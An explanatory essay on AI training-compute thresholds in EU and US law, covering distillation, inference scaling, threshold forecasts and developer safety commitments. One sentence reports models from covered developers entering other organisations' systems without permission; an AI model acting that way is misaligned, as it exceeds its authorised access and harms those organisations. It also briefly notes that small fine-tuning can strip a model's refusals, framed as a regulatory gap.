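Reasoning models learn largely through reinforcement learning, in which the developer rewards successful attempts at a task, and improving them this way may come to require much more compute. *How well does RL scale* reports that a 100-fold increase in inference compute often raises a model's score on a reasoning benchmark from 20 to 80 percent. The same gain from reinforcement learning takes about a 10,000-fold increase in the compute used for that training. Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden* replies to this line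 of argument that the data are thin and that developers have probably become much more efficient at reinforcement learning since the first reasoning models.

Developers can also save compute by building on models they already have. *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* (Pistillo and Villalobos, 2025) reports savings of 20 to 76 percent when a developer uses the parameters of a small model as part of a larger one and then continues training.

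### Distillation

In distillation, a developer trains a small "student" model on the outputs of a larger "teacher". The student needs much less training because it learns from examples the teacher has already worked out. DistilBERT, an early case, kept 97 percent of the capabilities of Google's BERT with 40 percent fewer parameters and about 3 percent of the training compute. Pistillo and Villalobos collect other examples in which distillation cut training compute by a factor of between 2.5 and 50. They suggest that regulators use a factor of ten as a working figure.

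Distillation saves training compute only if the teacher's compute is not counted. If a developer uses 10^26 FLOP to train a teacher and 10^25 to train a student, the two together use 1.1 × 10^26, more than the teacher alone. The developer might still train both because the student is cheaper to run. Pistillo and Villalobos point out that a company could keep the teacher secret and sell only the student, which would fall below a threshold that the teacher had crossed.

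A developer with little compute can also train its model on the answers of a rival's model, which is a form of distillation. Ho thinks this may help explain how the Chinese company DeepSeek came close to matching OpenAI's first reasoning model within months. But the new model generally inherits abilities that the rival's model already has. Distillation is therefore much better for spreading a capability than for creating one, and somebody still has to train the first model that has it.

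### Spending more compute at inference

A developer can also improve a finished model's answers without adding to its training compute, by letting it work longer on each question. The model might write a longer chain of reasoning, or produce many answers from which a program picks the best.

Pistillo and Villalobos estimate that using 100 to 1,000 times more inference compute per request can reduce the training compute needed for a given level of performance about a hundredfold. On this estimate, a model trained with 10^24 FLOP could match one trained with 10^26 if it used that much more compute for each answer. Performance usually levels off after that, but in mathematics and coding, 100,000 to a million times more inference compute can reduce the training compute needed by a factor of 1,000 to 10,000. This is probably because a computer can often check the answers, so a model can make many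 attempts and keep one that works.

The figures come from a 2023 Epoch AI analysis, which predates the first reasoning models. Ruiloba Portilla (2026), in *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds*, repeated the analysis with newer models. To score 70 percent on GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, models trained with about 10^25 FLOP used 111,300 tokens, while those trained with about 10^24 used 1.6 million. Models trained with a tenth of the compute therefore needed about 14 times as many tokens. Ruiloba Portilla gives the increase as 1.4 orders of magnitude, or 25-fold, but the paper's token counts imply about 1.2. The increase in inference compute may be less than 14-fold, because smaller models usually need fewer operations per token.

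The newer data also confirm that extra inference compute can replace training compute only up to a point. Returns to inference compute diminished in every release period examined, and models with more training compute scored higher at every inference budget. The benefit also varied by task. On a test of scientific programming, OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b gained five times as much from each additional token as gpt-oss-20b, which had about one-ninth of the training compute. On a test of tool use, the smaller model gained more. These results come from few models and mostly from technical subjects, and the training compute of many of the models is an estimate.

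Cost also limits the method. A developer pays for training once but pays for inference every time someone uses the model. A hundredfold increase in the cost of each answer would be ruinous for a service with a billion users, but a person who needs only a few very good answers might gladly pay it. Ruiloba Portilla estimates that the cost of reaching a given score on one index of AI performance falls about 73-fold a year, though the figure varies widely depending on how it is calculated.

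Developers can also use inference compute to produce training data. They could let a model reason at length, keep its best answers and train a new model of similar size on them. Repeating this cycle might raise capability without a large pre-training run. Ruiloba Portilla finds that the conditions for this are in place, since developers are building smaller models that are cheap to run, but he cannot tell from his data whether anyone is doing it successfully.

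All this makes a model's capability harder to state as a single number. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026) recommends that evaluators report performance as a curve over different amounts of inference compute. A model that looks safe when tested with one short attempt may prove much more capable when given more compute.

### Why the frontier can stay compute-bound

Algorithmic progress does not by itself remove the advantage of having more compute, because the developers with the most chips can use better algorithms too. If a new method makes training three times more efficient, a developer with 10^23 FLOP can do what used to take 3 × 10^23, but one with 10^26 can do what used to take 3 × 10^26 and so keeps its thousandfold advantage.

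The advantage grows if new methods work better at large scale, as Gundlach and colleagues found with the transformer. Small developers would also have trouble discovering such methods, because an idea that works only in a large training run may show little benefit in a small one. Gundlach and colleagues add that limits on compute, including regulatory ones, might therefore slow algorithmic progress itself.

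Mertens and colleagues found that scale alone could account for the entire improvement in the best models. They also found that the compute major developers needed to reach a modest fixed score fell 50-fold. When they included small developers, it fell almost 8,000-fold, but that figure depends on the single most efficient model at each date, so an outlier could easily distort it.

Control over compute can keep an actor away from the frontier for as long as the leaders continue to scale up. The *International AI Safety Report* calculates that the largest training runs would be roughly 3,000 times bigger if the present fivefold annual growth continued until 2030. But a model that can help an amateur make a pathogen is still dangerous when better models exist and hundreds of developers can afford to train one like it. Defenders with more advanced systems may be able to reduce the harm, but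 the original limit on who could build such a model will be gone.

### The dispute over compute as a proxy for risk

Sara Hooker, then head of Cohere's research laboratory, argued in a 2024 essay that the relationship between compute and risk is too uncertain and changeable to support thresholds. Cohere summarises her case in a policy paper, arguing that regulators in medicine and aviation set thresholds on quantities with a clear and well-tested connection to harm, such as a baby's birth weight, and that training compute has no such connection. On this view, a threshold could burden safe large models, miss dangerous small ones, and encourage developers to stay under the limit instead of reducing risk.

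Cohere supports this with examples of models outperforming much larger ones, such as Llama 3 8B over Falcon 180B and Cohere's own Aya 23 8B over BLOOM 176B. These comparisons are weaker than they look, because the numbers in the names are parameter counts in billions, which are a poor guide to training compute. The winning models were also newer, so the examples mostly illustrate algorithmic progress, which lets a fixed amount of compute produce a more capable model each year.

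Heim and Koessler reply that Hooker misjudges what thresholds are for. They see a threshold as an initial filter that identifies models deserving a closer look, so it does not have to measure risk. It does have to rely on something that is easy to measure and available before training begins. Capability tests are a better guide to risk, but nobody can run them before the model exists. Heim and Koessler also see algorithmic progress as a gradual change that regulators can adjust to, not as a way of evading the rule.

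The two sides disagree less than their language suggests. Cohere accepts that regulators might combine compute with other measures and update thresholds over time, as Heim and Koessler recommend. Ansari, a later critic, argues in *Beyond Training* (2026) that regulators should pay more attention to inference, but still considers training compute useful for a first screening.

The reply holds for new models at the frontier, where scale accounts for most of the differences in performance. If the filter catches some harmless models there, the damage is limited because testing can clear them. Missing a dangerous model is more serious, because that model then goes untested. This becomes more likely as efficiency improves, developers distil large models into small ones, and users use more compute for inference.

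Lowering the threshold each year would help, but regulators do not know how fast to lower it. If a capability needs 10^26 FLOP today, the threshold for catching it in four years would have to be about 5 × 10^24 FLOP if the requirement falls 2.1-fold a year, or 10^22 if it falls tenfold. A threshold of 10^22 would cover many more developers, most of whose models might pose little danger. Heim and Koessler note that this burden, along with better evidence that some models are safe, could even justify raising a threshold.

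## How compute thresholds work in law

Legislators have had to pick a number despite this uncertainty. The European Union chose 10^25 FLOP, and the main American rules use 10^26. A law must also specify which operations count, who counts them, when the duty begins and what the developer must then do.

| Rule | Trigger | Main duties | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, general-purpose models | About 10^23 FLOP, plus the ability to generate language, or images or video from text | Documentation, copyright policy, summary of training data | Applies since August 2025; fines possible since August 2026 |
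| EU AI Act, systemic risk | More than 10^25 FLOP, or a decision by the Commission | The duties above, plus testing, risk reduction, incident reports and security | Same dates |
| US Executive Order 14110 | More than 10^26 operations | Reports to the government on training plans, security and test results | Revoked January 2025 |
| California SB 53 | More than 10^26 operations; extra duties above $500 million in revenue | Public report on each model, incident reports; a published safety framework for large developers | In force since January 2026 |
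| New York RAISE Act | More than 10^26 operations and $500 million in revenue | Published safety framework, incident reports within 72 hours | Takes effect January 1, 2027 |
| Illinois SB 315 | Large frontier developers | Similar to California's, plus yearly independent audits from 2028 | Takes effect at the start of 2027 |

### What counts in the European Union

The AI Act places its duties on the "provider" of a general-purpose model, usually the company that develops the model and offers it on the EU market. The Act defines such a model as one that can competently perform a wide range of tasks. This definition is little help to a small developer trying to decide whether its model qualifies.

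The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) therefore add a rule of thumb. A model probably qualifies as general-purpose if its training took more than 10^23 FLOP and it can generate text or speech, or turn text into images or video. Developers typically use about that much compute to train a model with one billion parameters on a large dataset. But a model that can only transcribe speech does not qualify even if its training took 10^24 FLOP, and an unusually versatile model qualifies even if its training took less than 10^23.

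The EU's AI Act uses a compute threshold as a shortcut for judging a model's capability. Under the Act, the EU presumes that a model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP has "high-impact capabilities", meaning capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models, and classes it as posing systemic risk. The Commission, the EU's executive, can also put a model below the threshold in this class, on its own initiative or after an alert from a scientific panel.

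For the 10^25 test, a provider has to add up nearly all the compute that contributed to the model's abilities, including pre-training, fine-tuning and the generation of private synthetic data. A provider that generates 100 examples and trains on the best ten must count the compute for all 100. Every operation counts equally, whatever its numerical precision.

The Commission lets providers leave out failed experiments, research that only helps staff learn better methods, and the training of separate reward models for reinforcement learning when they count a model's training compute. They can also leave out safety tests, which is sensible because thorough testing would otherwise push a model towards the threshold.

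When a developer distils a large model into a small one, the small model's total also excludes the compute used to train the large one. This exclusion is harder to defend because it leaves open the loophole that Pistillo and Villalobos describe, in which a company keeps the large model secret and sells only a small one that falls below the threshold. The Commission could still designate the small model, but it would have to notice it first.

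### Who counts, and when the duty begins

The provider does the counting. It can use the 6ND formula or start from the hardware:

C = N × L × H × U

Here N is the number of chips, L is the time in seconds, H is each chip's peak speed and U is the share of that speed the developer achieved. The Commission gives the example of a one-billion-parameter model that took 370,000 H100-hours to train. At a peak of 989 trillion operations per second and 50 percent utilisation, the total is about 6.5 × 10^23 FLOP, more than six times the figure for a general-purpose model.

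The estimate must be accurate to within 30 percent, in the provider's own best judgement. A provider that estimates 9 × 10^24 FLOP could therefore have used 1.17 × 10^25 without breaching the accuracy guidance. The provider must document its assumptions, but the Commission still relies heavily on self-reporting.

Providers may have to notify the Commission before training begins. Large training runs need planning and chips reserved in advance, so the Commission expects providers to estimate the total training compute before starting the main pre-training run. If the estimate exceeds 10^25 floating-point operations, the provider has two weeks to notify the Commission, giving the estimate to two significant figures and explaining the method. A provider that expects to stay below the threshold has to keep monitoring its total.

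That monitoring continues after release. The Commission treats everything a provider does to a model after pre-training starts as part of the same model's life, so further reinforcement learning could carry a model over the threshold a year after it went on sale. Providers therefore can't avoid the threshold by releasing a model just below it and improving it afterwards.

### What the European duties are

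All providers of general-purpose models must have a copyright policy, publish a summary of their training data, keep technical documentation and give information to companies that build on the model. Providers of genuinely open-source models are exempt from the last two duties, unless the model poses systemic risk.

Above 10^25 FLOP, the provider must also test the model, including by trying to make it misbehave, and assess and reduce systemic risks. It must report serious incidents and protect the model and the hardware that holds it. The European Commission's *General FAQ* explains that providers can show compliance by following an approved code of practice or by proving that their own methods are adequate.

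These duties have applied since August 2, 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them for the first year. Stan (2026) reports in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* that the Commission can now evaluate models, restrict access to them and impose fines of up to 3 percent of worldwide turnover or €15 million. Providers have until August 2027 to make models that were on the market before August 2025 comply.

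The guidelines do not bind providers, and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively. But the guidelines show how the Commission intends to enforce the Act, so a company that departs from them takes a risk.

### Contesting and changing the European threshold

When a provider notifies the Commission, it can argue that its model lacks high-impact capabilities. It might submit benchmark scores, or forecast scores if training is not finished. The provider bears the burden of proof, and its duties continue while the Commission decides. If the Commission agrees, the extra duties end, but the provider must notify the Commission again if the relevant facts change.

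A provider cannot avoid the classification by pointing to its safeguards. The Commission reasons that a well-protected model still poses risks that someone has to keep assessing. Without this rule, a company could avoid the duty to test its safeguards by promising that they work.

The right to contest becomes more useful as frontier models improve, because the Commission compares a model with the most advanced ones at the time of notification, not with a fixed level of ability. A company that trained a model with 2 × 10^25 FLOP today could point out that Grok 4 took about 25 times as much. The Commission could thus release weaker models from the extra duties one by one without changing the threshold, but each case would take work by both the company and the Commission.

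The threshold number is meant to be easy to change. Article 51 requires the Commission to amend it when necessary to keep up with better algorithms and hardware. The Commission can do so through a delegated act, a form of secondary legislation that avoids reopening the whole law.

In practice, the Commission has not changed the threshold, which was still 10^25 on July 27, 2026 (European Commission, *Article 51*). Bertuzzi (2025), in *EU countries will soon be informed on updating 'systemic' AI model threshold*, reported that France and Germany wanted a higher figure to ease the burden on their companies. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio was among the experts who supported a revision. LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026) describes an internal note that listed a review of the threshold among that year's priorities. Two months later, Bertuzzi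 (2026), in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test*, found that the Commission had still not committed to an update.

The delay may reflect a conflict between two aims. A higher threshold would exempt models that are no longer near the frontier. But reaching a given capability takes less compute each year, which is a reason to lower the threshold if the aim is to cover every model with that capability.

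### The American thresholds

President Biden's Executive Order 14110, issued in October 2023, required companies to report to the federal government if they were training, or planning to train, a model with more than 10^26 operations. They had to describe their training plans, say who held the model's parameters and how those parameters were protected, and share safety test results. For models trained mainly on biological sequence data, the threshold was 10^23 operations. Owners of computing clusters had to report any with a theoretical speed above 10^20 operations per second and fast internal networking.

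The order let the Secretary of Commerce revise these figures without going to Congress. But a new president could revoke the order just as easily, and President Trump did so on his first day in office in January 2025. The Biden administration's AI Diffusion Framework, an export rule that applied the 10^26 figure to certain "controlled models", did not last either.

States have since adopted the 10^26 figure. The California Legislature's *SB 53* (2025), which the governor signed in September, covers catastrophic risks, such as a model contributing to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than a billion dollars in damage. Its compute count includes the original training run and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material modification. The statute lacks the Commission's detailed list of what to exclude, so developers have more discretion over how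 they count compute.

In California, every developer of a model above the threshold must report critical safety incidents, normally within 15 days, and publish a report when it releases a new model. The release report goes on the developer's website, whereas the comparable European disclosures go to regulators (Davis Wright Tremaine, *California enacts AI frontier model disclosure law*, 2025). A developer whose revenue, including that of its affiliates, exceeded $500 million in the previous year must also publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risks.

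Unlike the European threshold, California's is a definition, so a developer cannot escape it by showing that its model is weak. This matters less than it would in Europe because California's duties are mostly about disclosure. The state's Department of Technology will recommend updates each year from 2027, but only the legislature can change the number.

New York's RAISE Act gives developers 72 hours, rather than 15 days, to report incidents. The Paypers, a trade publication, reported in *New York RAISE Act* (November 2026) that the state had opened registration for large developers and could fine them up to $1 million for a first violation. Illinois's SB 315 is the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster in *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (July 2026). The audits begin in 2028, so until then the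 states will depend mainly on developers' own disclosures.

### One model under several rules

Llama 3.1-405B, which took about 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP, shows how much depends on the choice of number:

| Figure | Llama's compute as a multiple of it | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 10^23 (EU guidance) | 380 | General-purpose model |
| 10^25 (EU AI Act) | 3.8 | Presumed systemic risk |
| 10^26 (Executive Order 14110, California, New York) | 0.38 | Below the threshold |

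In the EU, the model would be well above the 10^25 threshold even if the compute estimate were off by 30 percent in either direction. Meta published the parameters, but the open-source exemption does not cover models with systemic risk. Because the model was released in July 2024, however, Meta has until August 2027 to comply.

In the United States, Meta would have needed about 2.6 times as much compute to reach the threshold. Llama 3.1-405B would not by itself bring Meta under California's law. Meta's revenue is far above $500 million, but the law's revenue test applies only to companies that have crossed the compute threshold with some model. The Llama cluster would also have fallen short of the executive order's hardware test. Its 24,000 chips, at 989 trillion operations per second each, had a combined peak of about 2.4 × 10^19 operations per second, a quarter of the reporting level.

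### Retraining somebody else's model

Anyone can download Llama 3.1-405B and train it further, so regulators have to decide who is responsible for the result. The Commission treats a company as the provider of the modified model if the modification takes more than a third of the compute used to train the original. It considers a change of that size likely to alter the model's risks in ways the first developer could not foresee.

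For Llama 3.1-405B, a third of the training compute is about 1.3 × 10^25 FLOP. To use that much, a firm would have to train the model on another 5.2 trillion tokens, which would take 1,000 H100s about a year at the speed Meta achieved. Ordinary fine-tuning uses far less. Even the largest case Heim and Koessler found used about 14 percent of pre-training compute, less than half of what the rule requires.

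A firm that crossed the threshold would become the provider of a model with systemic risk. It would have to notify the Commission, test the model, reduce the risks, report incidents and secure the system. The documentation and summary of training data would only have to cover the firm's own changes.

The rule produces some odd results. A firm that trains a new model from scratch with 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP is above the systemic-risk threshold. If it uses the same amount of compute to improve Llama 3.1-405B, it stays below one-third of the compute Meta used to train that model and normally takes on no duties as a provider, even though the finished model is probably more capable than the one trained from scratch. If Meta had not disclosed its figure and the firm could not estimate it, the Commission would set the limit at a third of 10^25, or about 3.3 × 10^24, and the firm would have the duties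 it now avoids.

A third of training compute is also a poor test of how dangerous a modification is, because a small amount of fine-tuning can remove a model's refusal to answer harmful questions. The Commission could decide such a case differently, since it calls the criterion indicative and says what matters is whether a model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk has changed significantly. It admits that few modifications currently meet the criterion and describes it as mainly forward-looking.

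California's approach gives a different result. A firm could add 6.2 × 10^25 FLOP to Llama, bringing the model's total to 10^26, and apparently still fall outside the law, because the statute defines a frontier developer by the compute the developer itself has used or intends to use.

### How many models the thresholds will capture

A fixed threshold covers more models every year as developers get more chips. Kumar and Manning (2025), in *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, forecast how many released models will have exceeded each figure by the end of 2028:

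| Threshold | Models in April 2025 | Median forecast for the end of 2028 | 90 percent interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^25 FLOP | About 30 | 165 | 103–306 |
| 10^26 FLOP | 2 | 81 | 45–148 |

They first projected the total compute used for AI, with a median growth rate of 4.1-fold a year. They assumed that developers would use 40 percent of it to train released models in 2025 and 2026, and 30 percent in 2027 and 2028. They then divided this training compute among models of different sizes, following the pattern from 2017 to 2023. Most training compute goes to the biggest models. In 2023, about 90 percent went to models within a factor of ten of the largest.

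The medians imply that an average of about 37 models a year will cross the EU threshold between April 2025 and the end of 2028, with more in the later years. The April 2025 counts cannot test this forecast because they are its starting point. Bertuzzi reported in April 2026 that tens of models would probably cross the EU threshold in the following months, which offers a rough check. The supply of chips has also kept up with the forecast. Kumar and Manning gave the most weight to a growth estimate that assumes the stock of AI computing power grows 2.25-fold a year, and Epoch AI later measured growth of 2.6-fold.

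The number of models the EU regulates will differ from these figures. The AI Act does not cover models available only in China, for example, and older models have until 2027 to comply. But the forecast relies on a database of notable models, which misses some lesser-known ones, and it does not count modified versions. The EU will have fewer companies than models to supervise, because large developers release several models each.

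Raising the EU's threshold to 10^26 FLOP would roughly halve the number of models covered at the end of 2028, to 81. That is still more than twice the number that exceeded 10^25 in April 2025, so the EU would have to decide again within a few years whether to raise the threshold.

### A threshold that moves with the frontier

Alternatively, a law could cover every model trained with at least a tenth of the compute used in the largest training run so far. Kumar and Manning's median forecast is that 14 to 16 models a year would meet this test from 2025 to 2028, with a 90 percent interval of 6 to 35. A regulator could plan its staffing around such a number, and legislators would not have to keep revising the law.

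But a model can stop being covered by the rule without becoming any safer. When Meta released Llama 3.1-405B, the largest known run was about 5 × 10^25 FLOP, so the cut-off would have been 5 × 10^24, and the model would have been well above it. Once xAI had trained Grok 4, the cut-off would have been about 5 × 10^25, and a new model the size of Llama 3.1-405B would have fallen below it. Exempting such a model makes sense if the aim is to examine new and poorly understood capabilities, but much less sense for a known danger, such as help with making a pathogen.

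Developers would also need to know the size of the largest run, which companies often keep secret. A regulator could collect the figures in confidence and announce the cut-off, but a company planning a months-long training run would want to know the cut-off in advance.

### Revenue and spending

A revenue test protects small companies and universities from duties they can't easily afford. It is also easy to check, since companies already keep audited accounts. But revenue measures the ability to pay for safeguards, not the need for them. A new company with wealthy investors could train a frontier model before it had sold anything. California sensibly applies the lighter duties to every developer above 10^26 operations and uses revenue only to decide who has the heavier ones. New York leaves a larger gap by excluding companies with revenue below $500 million.

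Legislators have also considered the cost of training. The version of the RAISE Act that New York's legislature first passed in 2025 covered models trained with more than 10^26 operations at a compute cost of more than $100 million. It also covered models distilled from them at a cost of more than $5 million, which would have closed the gap that the EU's guidance leaves open.

As chips get cheaper, it takes more compute to reach a spending threshold. If an H100 rents for $2 an hour and works at the speed Meta achieved, 10^26 operations cost about $139 million. If the price halves, they cost about $69 million, and the same run falls below a $100 million threshold. This keeps the number of regulated developers down, but a model can escape the rule just because somebody found a cheaper way to train it. Cost is also easier to manipulate than a count of operations, particularly for a company that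 owns its chips or rents them from an investor at a special price.

### Capability tests and mandatory outside testing

A law could instead apply to any model that shows a dangerous ability in a test. The AI Act already allows this in principle, since high-impact capabilities are the legal standard and compute only creates a presumption that a model has them. The Commission has said it may later use benchmarks to help decide which models count as general-purpose. Testing for dangerous abilities would cover small models that compute thresholds miss and exempt large models that turn out to be harmless.

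Deciding which models to test is difficult, since testing every model would be a huge burden. The Commission also acknowledges that outside testing is a young field whose methods may be inconsistent at first. If two evaluators disagree about a model near the limit, its developer will not know which rules apply.

Heim and Koessler propose using compute as a first filter and basing what happens next on test results. *Policy on the AI Exponential*, a June 2026 essay by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposes a federal law of this kind. Qualified third parties would have to test every model above a compute threshold for four kinds of risk: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control of AI systems, and automated research that could speed up the other three. The government could block a model's release if the results showed an unacceptable danger. Developers would also have to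 protect their models from theft and promptly report incidents in the four areas.

Amodei argues that the case for regulation has changed. In 2023 and 2024, nobody knew exactly what form the risks would take, so Anthropic supported laws that required developers to disclose their safety practices, including SB 53, the RAISE Act and SB 315. He believes that Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model with powerful hacking abilities, has since shown that some of the dangers are real. He compares AI with aviation, where an aircraft must pass technical tests before it can carry passengers.

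Amodei's proposal would change who judges a model's safety. The AI Act makes providers responsible for evaluating their own models, and under SB 53 they publish their own assessments. Amodei would give the task to a government agency or to private testers that the government authorises and inspects. Because the power to block products could be abused, he would limit it to the four risks and add protections against political favouritism.

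Anthropic would have to obey this law but could also benefit from it, because an established company can pay for testing more easily than a new competitor can. A more basic problem is that the government would act when a developer wanted to deploy a model, but automated AI research, one of the four risks, can begin inside the laboratory as soon as a model is good enough. Unless the law treated internal use as deployment, a developer could use an untested model to help build the next one.

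## Why a threshold may not make willing developers safe

A developer can count its training compute correctly, carry out every legal duty that follows, and still release a dangerous model. A threshold determines which developers the law covers. The safety of their models depends on what those developers do next and on whether anyone yet knows how to make such models safe.

### What a legal duty can produce

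The current laws require covered developers to test their models, publish safety plans, report incidents or protect their models from theft. Companies can do some of this with known methods. Protecting a file from thieves, for example, is a hard but familiar problem. Alignment, which means getting a model to pursue the goals its developers intend, is less well understood. A law can require a developer to test for misalignment, but if the test finds a problem, the developer may have no reliable way to fix it.

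A developer could also follow its safety plan faithfully and still be unsafe, because the plan itself may be inadequate. California requires large developers to follow a published framework for managing catastrophic risks, but each developer writes its own. Developers covered by threshold laws have reported serious incidents, including some in which their models entered other organisations' systems without permission.

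How much this matters depends on how close researchers are to better methods. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) argues that developers can make the risks of AI "very small" if they train models carefully, learn to see what the models are doing, and hold them back when something looks wrong. Lifland (2026), who writes for the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group that wants AI research paused, disagrees in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*. He thinks that making the risk very small would take many years of slower development. A law that spread today's best practice to every frontier developer would achieve a great deal if Amodei is right, but if Lifland is right, a developer could adopt every known safeguard and still lack the one it needed. Amodei has a stake in the question, since Anthropic's strategy assumes that a careful company can build advanced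 AI safely.

Courts could make the problem worse by treating compliance with AI law as proof that a developer had taken reasonable care. Amodei opposes this, and Mowshowitz (2026) quotes him with approval in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*. Amodei wants companies to remain liable for harm they cause through carelessness, even if they have met every statutory duty. A developer that noticed a danger the official tests had missed would then have a financial reason to deal with it. Both writers think liability alone would be too weak.

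### How honest compliance can fail

European law makes developers estimate their training compute before the main run begins, and an honest estimate can be wrong. Suppose a company plans to train a model with 100 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens. The 6ND formula gives 9 × 10^24 FLOP, just under the EU threshold, so the company does not prepare for the extra duties. The early results are promising, so the company adds reinforcement learning that takes another 2 × 10^24 FLOP. This brings the total to 1.1 × 10^25, and the company must now notify the Commission, test the model and secure it. But by then it has spent months training the model under weaker security. It may also have skipped precautions that are expensive to add later, such as filtering dangerous material out of the pre-training data.

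Mertens and colleagues found that efficiency varies widely even within one company, so a developer can have the right compute estimate and still wrongly forecast the model's abilities. If it planned its safeguards around the abilities it expected, its security staff may not be prepared for the model.

A model below the threshold may be dangerous without its developer realising. In *Beyond Training*, Ansari describes how a model with modest abilities can become a powerful agent once someone gives it tools and lasting memory, then runs it in a loop. A customer might do this months after the release. Ansari finds that the EU threshold, Biden's revoked order and Britain's voluntary code all attach duties to training compute and none to inference. The European Commission could still designate the model as a systemic risk, but the developer would not learn of the change from its own compute count.

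Some risks, such as those of automated AI research, arise before a company releases anything. According to Ansari, the EU's AI Act covers internal use with only narrow exceptions, but nobody has worked out in detail how its duties should apply there. Amodei's federal proposal of June 2026 focused on model releases. In November he also called for a risk assessment whenever a company starts training a new frontier model or using it internally. He would let the government block either step.

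### Self-reported compliance

*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) found that the same three regimes all relied on compute figures from developers. None had an independent technical means of checking whether the figures were accurate or whether developers had disclosed every relevant training run. Nor could they tell whether developers had avoided the threshold by distilling a model or splitting a run between data centres. In Britain, the AI Security Institute tests models before release, but only by agreement with their developers.

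The lack of outside checks would matter even if every developer were honest. Nobody outside the company would catch an arithmetic mistake or a training run that staff had wrongly left out. Test results also need interpretation, and the people who decide whether they are acceptable usually work for a company that profits from the release. An honest developer also can't prove its honesty to its rivals, who may suspect it of cutting corners and cut corners themselves.

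### The cost of being careful alone

Everyone benefits when a company avoids a disaster, but the company alone pays for the precautions, and it may lose customers and investors to a competitor that takes fewer. If all companies reason this way, they may all end up less careful than any would like. In July 2026, 1,386 employees of frontier AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement describing "intense competitive pressure" on each company and country not to slow down alone. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop ways to deliberately slow the whole field.

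Amodei accepts that competition can drive standards down, but he believes that companies can also compete on safety, which he calls a race to the top. When recruits join Anthropic because of one of its safety practices, he asks them to give that reason to the companies they turned down. He says those companies almost always become more interested in the practice. The evidence for this is his own account. The method probably works best for practices that recruits can see and rivals can adopt cheaply, so it is less likely to work for a long delay to a valuable model, which recruits can't see and which would be expensive for rivals to copy.

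Amodei also admits that the strategy works better for a company in the lead, and that such a company speeds up the whole field. Mowshowitz thinks this is a bad trade, in which Anthropic encourages its rivals to hurry towards superintelligence (AI far more capable than people) and raises safety standards only to a level that is still much too low.

### How safety work can raise the total risk

*The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) summarises a model of technology races by Stafford, Trager and Dafoe in which investment in safety can increase risk by encouraging competitors to deploy less mature systems sooner. Closely matched competitors are especially dangerous in the model. It combines features of a nuclear arms race, in which each state weighs the power it gains from a weapon against the risk of catastrophe, and a patent race, in which nobody knows who will succeed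 and the first to finish gains an advantage.

An example with invented numbers, not from their model, shows how this could happen. A developer can deploy a system now or spend another year improving it. Safety work halves the chance of a catastrophe either way.

| | Deploy now | Wait a year |
|---|---|---|
| Without safety work | 20% | 4% |
| With safety work | 10% | 2% |

A developer has a rival close behind, so it will accept a risk of up to 10 percent to deploy first. Without safety work, deploying now would exceed that limit, so the developer waits and the risk is 4 percent. With safety work, the risk of deploying now falls to 10 percent, so the developer deploys at once. The safety work has therefore raised the actual risk from 4 percent to 10 percent.

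If the rival were far behind, the developer might accept a risk of only 5 percent to deploy early. It would then wait with or without the safety work, which would cut the risk from 4 percent to 2. A larger safety improvement would also change the result. If the work reduced the risk tenfold, deploying now would carry a 2 percent risk, compared with 4 percent for waiting a year without the work.

The model therefore gives no reason to avoid safety work in general. The danger comes from modest improvements that make a hasty release look acceptable, and it is an open question how often real developers release early for this reason. But the model shows a weakness in laws that require tests and plans but let the developer choose the release date. A company could do better safety work because of the law and then use the result to justify an earlier release.

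### Anthropic's training delay

In late 2026 Anthropic chose on its own to accept a delay for the sake of caution. Amodei disclosed on November 30 that the company was delaying the training of its next model (Lotz, 2026, *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*). According to the passage quoted in full in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026), Anthropic had put off pre-training by at least six weeks, from November to January, mainly to improve the model's alignment and the security of its parameters. No incident had prompted the decision.

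No compute threshold required the delay either. Anthropic delayed because it had decided its existing safeguards were not good enough for the next generation of models. A developer that cared only about its legal duties could have filed the required reports and started training in November.

Amodei calls a six-week delay "very substantial" because the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. It would use up nearly half of a three-month lead. But in the AI Futures Project's model, the delay postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days, an estimate Lifland thinks is slightly too low. While one large training run waits, Anthropic's staff can keep running experiments and improving existing models, and the postponed run can presumably use whatever they learn.

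The estimate covers only the delay to dangerous capabilities. It leaves out the better security and alignment that were Anthropic's main reasons for waiting, and these could be worth far more than three days. Outsiders also cannot easily tell whether Anthropic really delayed its training. One commenter on StanislavKrym's post asked whether Anthropic had just finished a pre-training run and would have moved its chips to post-training anyway. Another replied that an employee would probably expose a false claim made so publicly. A compute threshold could not show whether a run was delayed, because a delayed run uses as many operations as one that starts on time.

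Anthropic has also adopted a waiting period for internal use. Häggström (2026) quotes the commitment in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*: for 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier, the company will not use it for research meant to make future models more capable. Amodei suggests that the law should require 60 to 90 days at first. The waiting period is meant to slow the cycle in which each model helps build the next.

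Lifland estimated the effect of such waiting periods, and Gould and Bostock (2026) did the same in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*. Both analyses use models from the AI Futures Project, so their rough agreement is not independent confirmation.

| Measure | Estimated effect |
|---|---|
| Six-week delay to one pre-training run | Dangerous capabilities 2–3 days later (Lifland) |
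| 14-day waiting period | Full automation of AI research about 2 weeks later (Lifland); superintelligence 37 days later (Gould and Bostock) |
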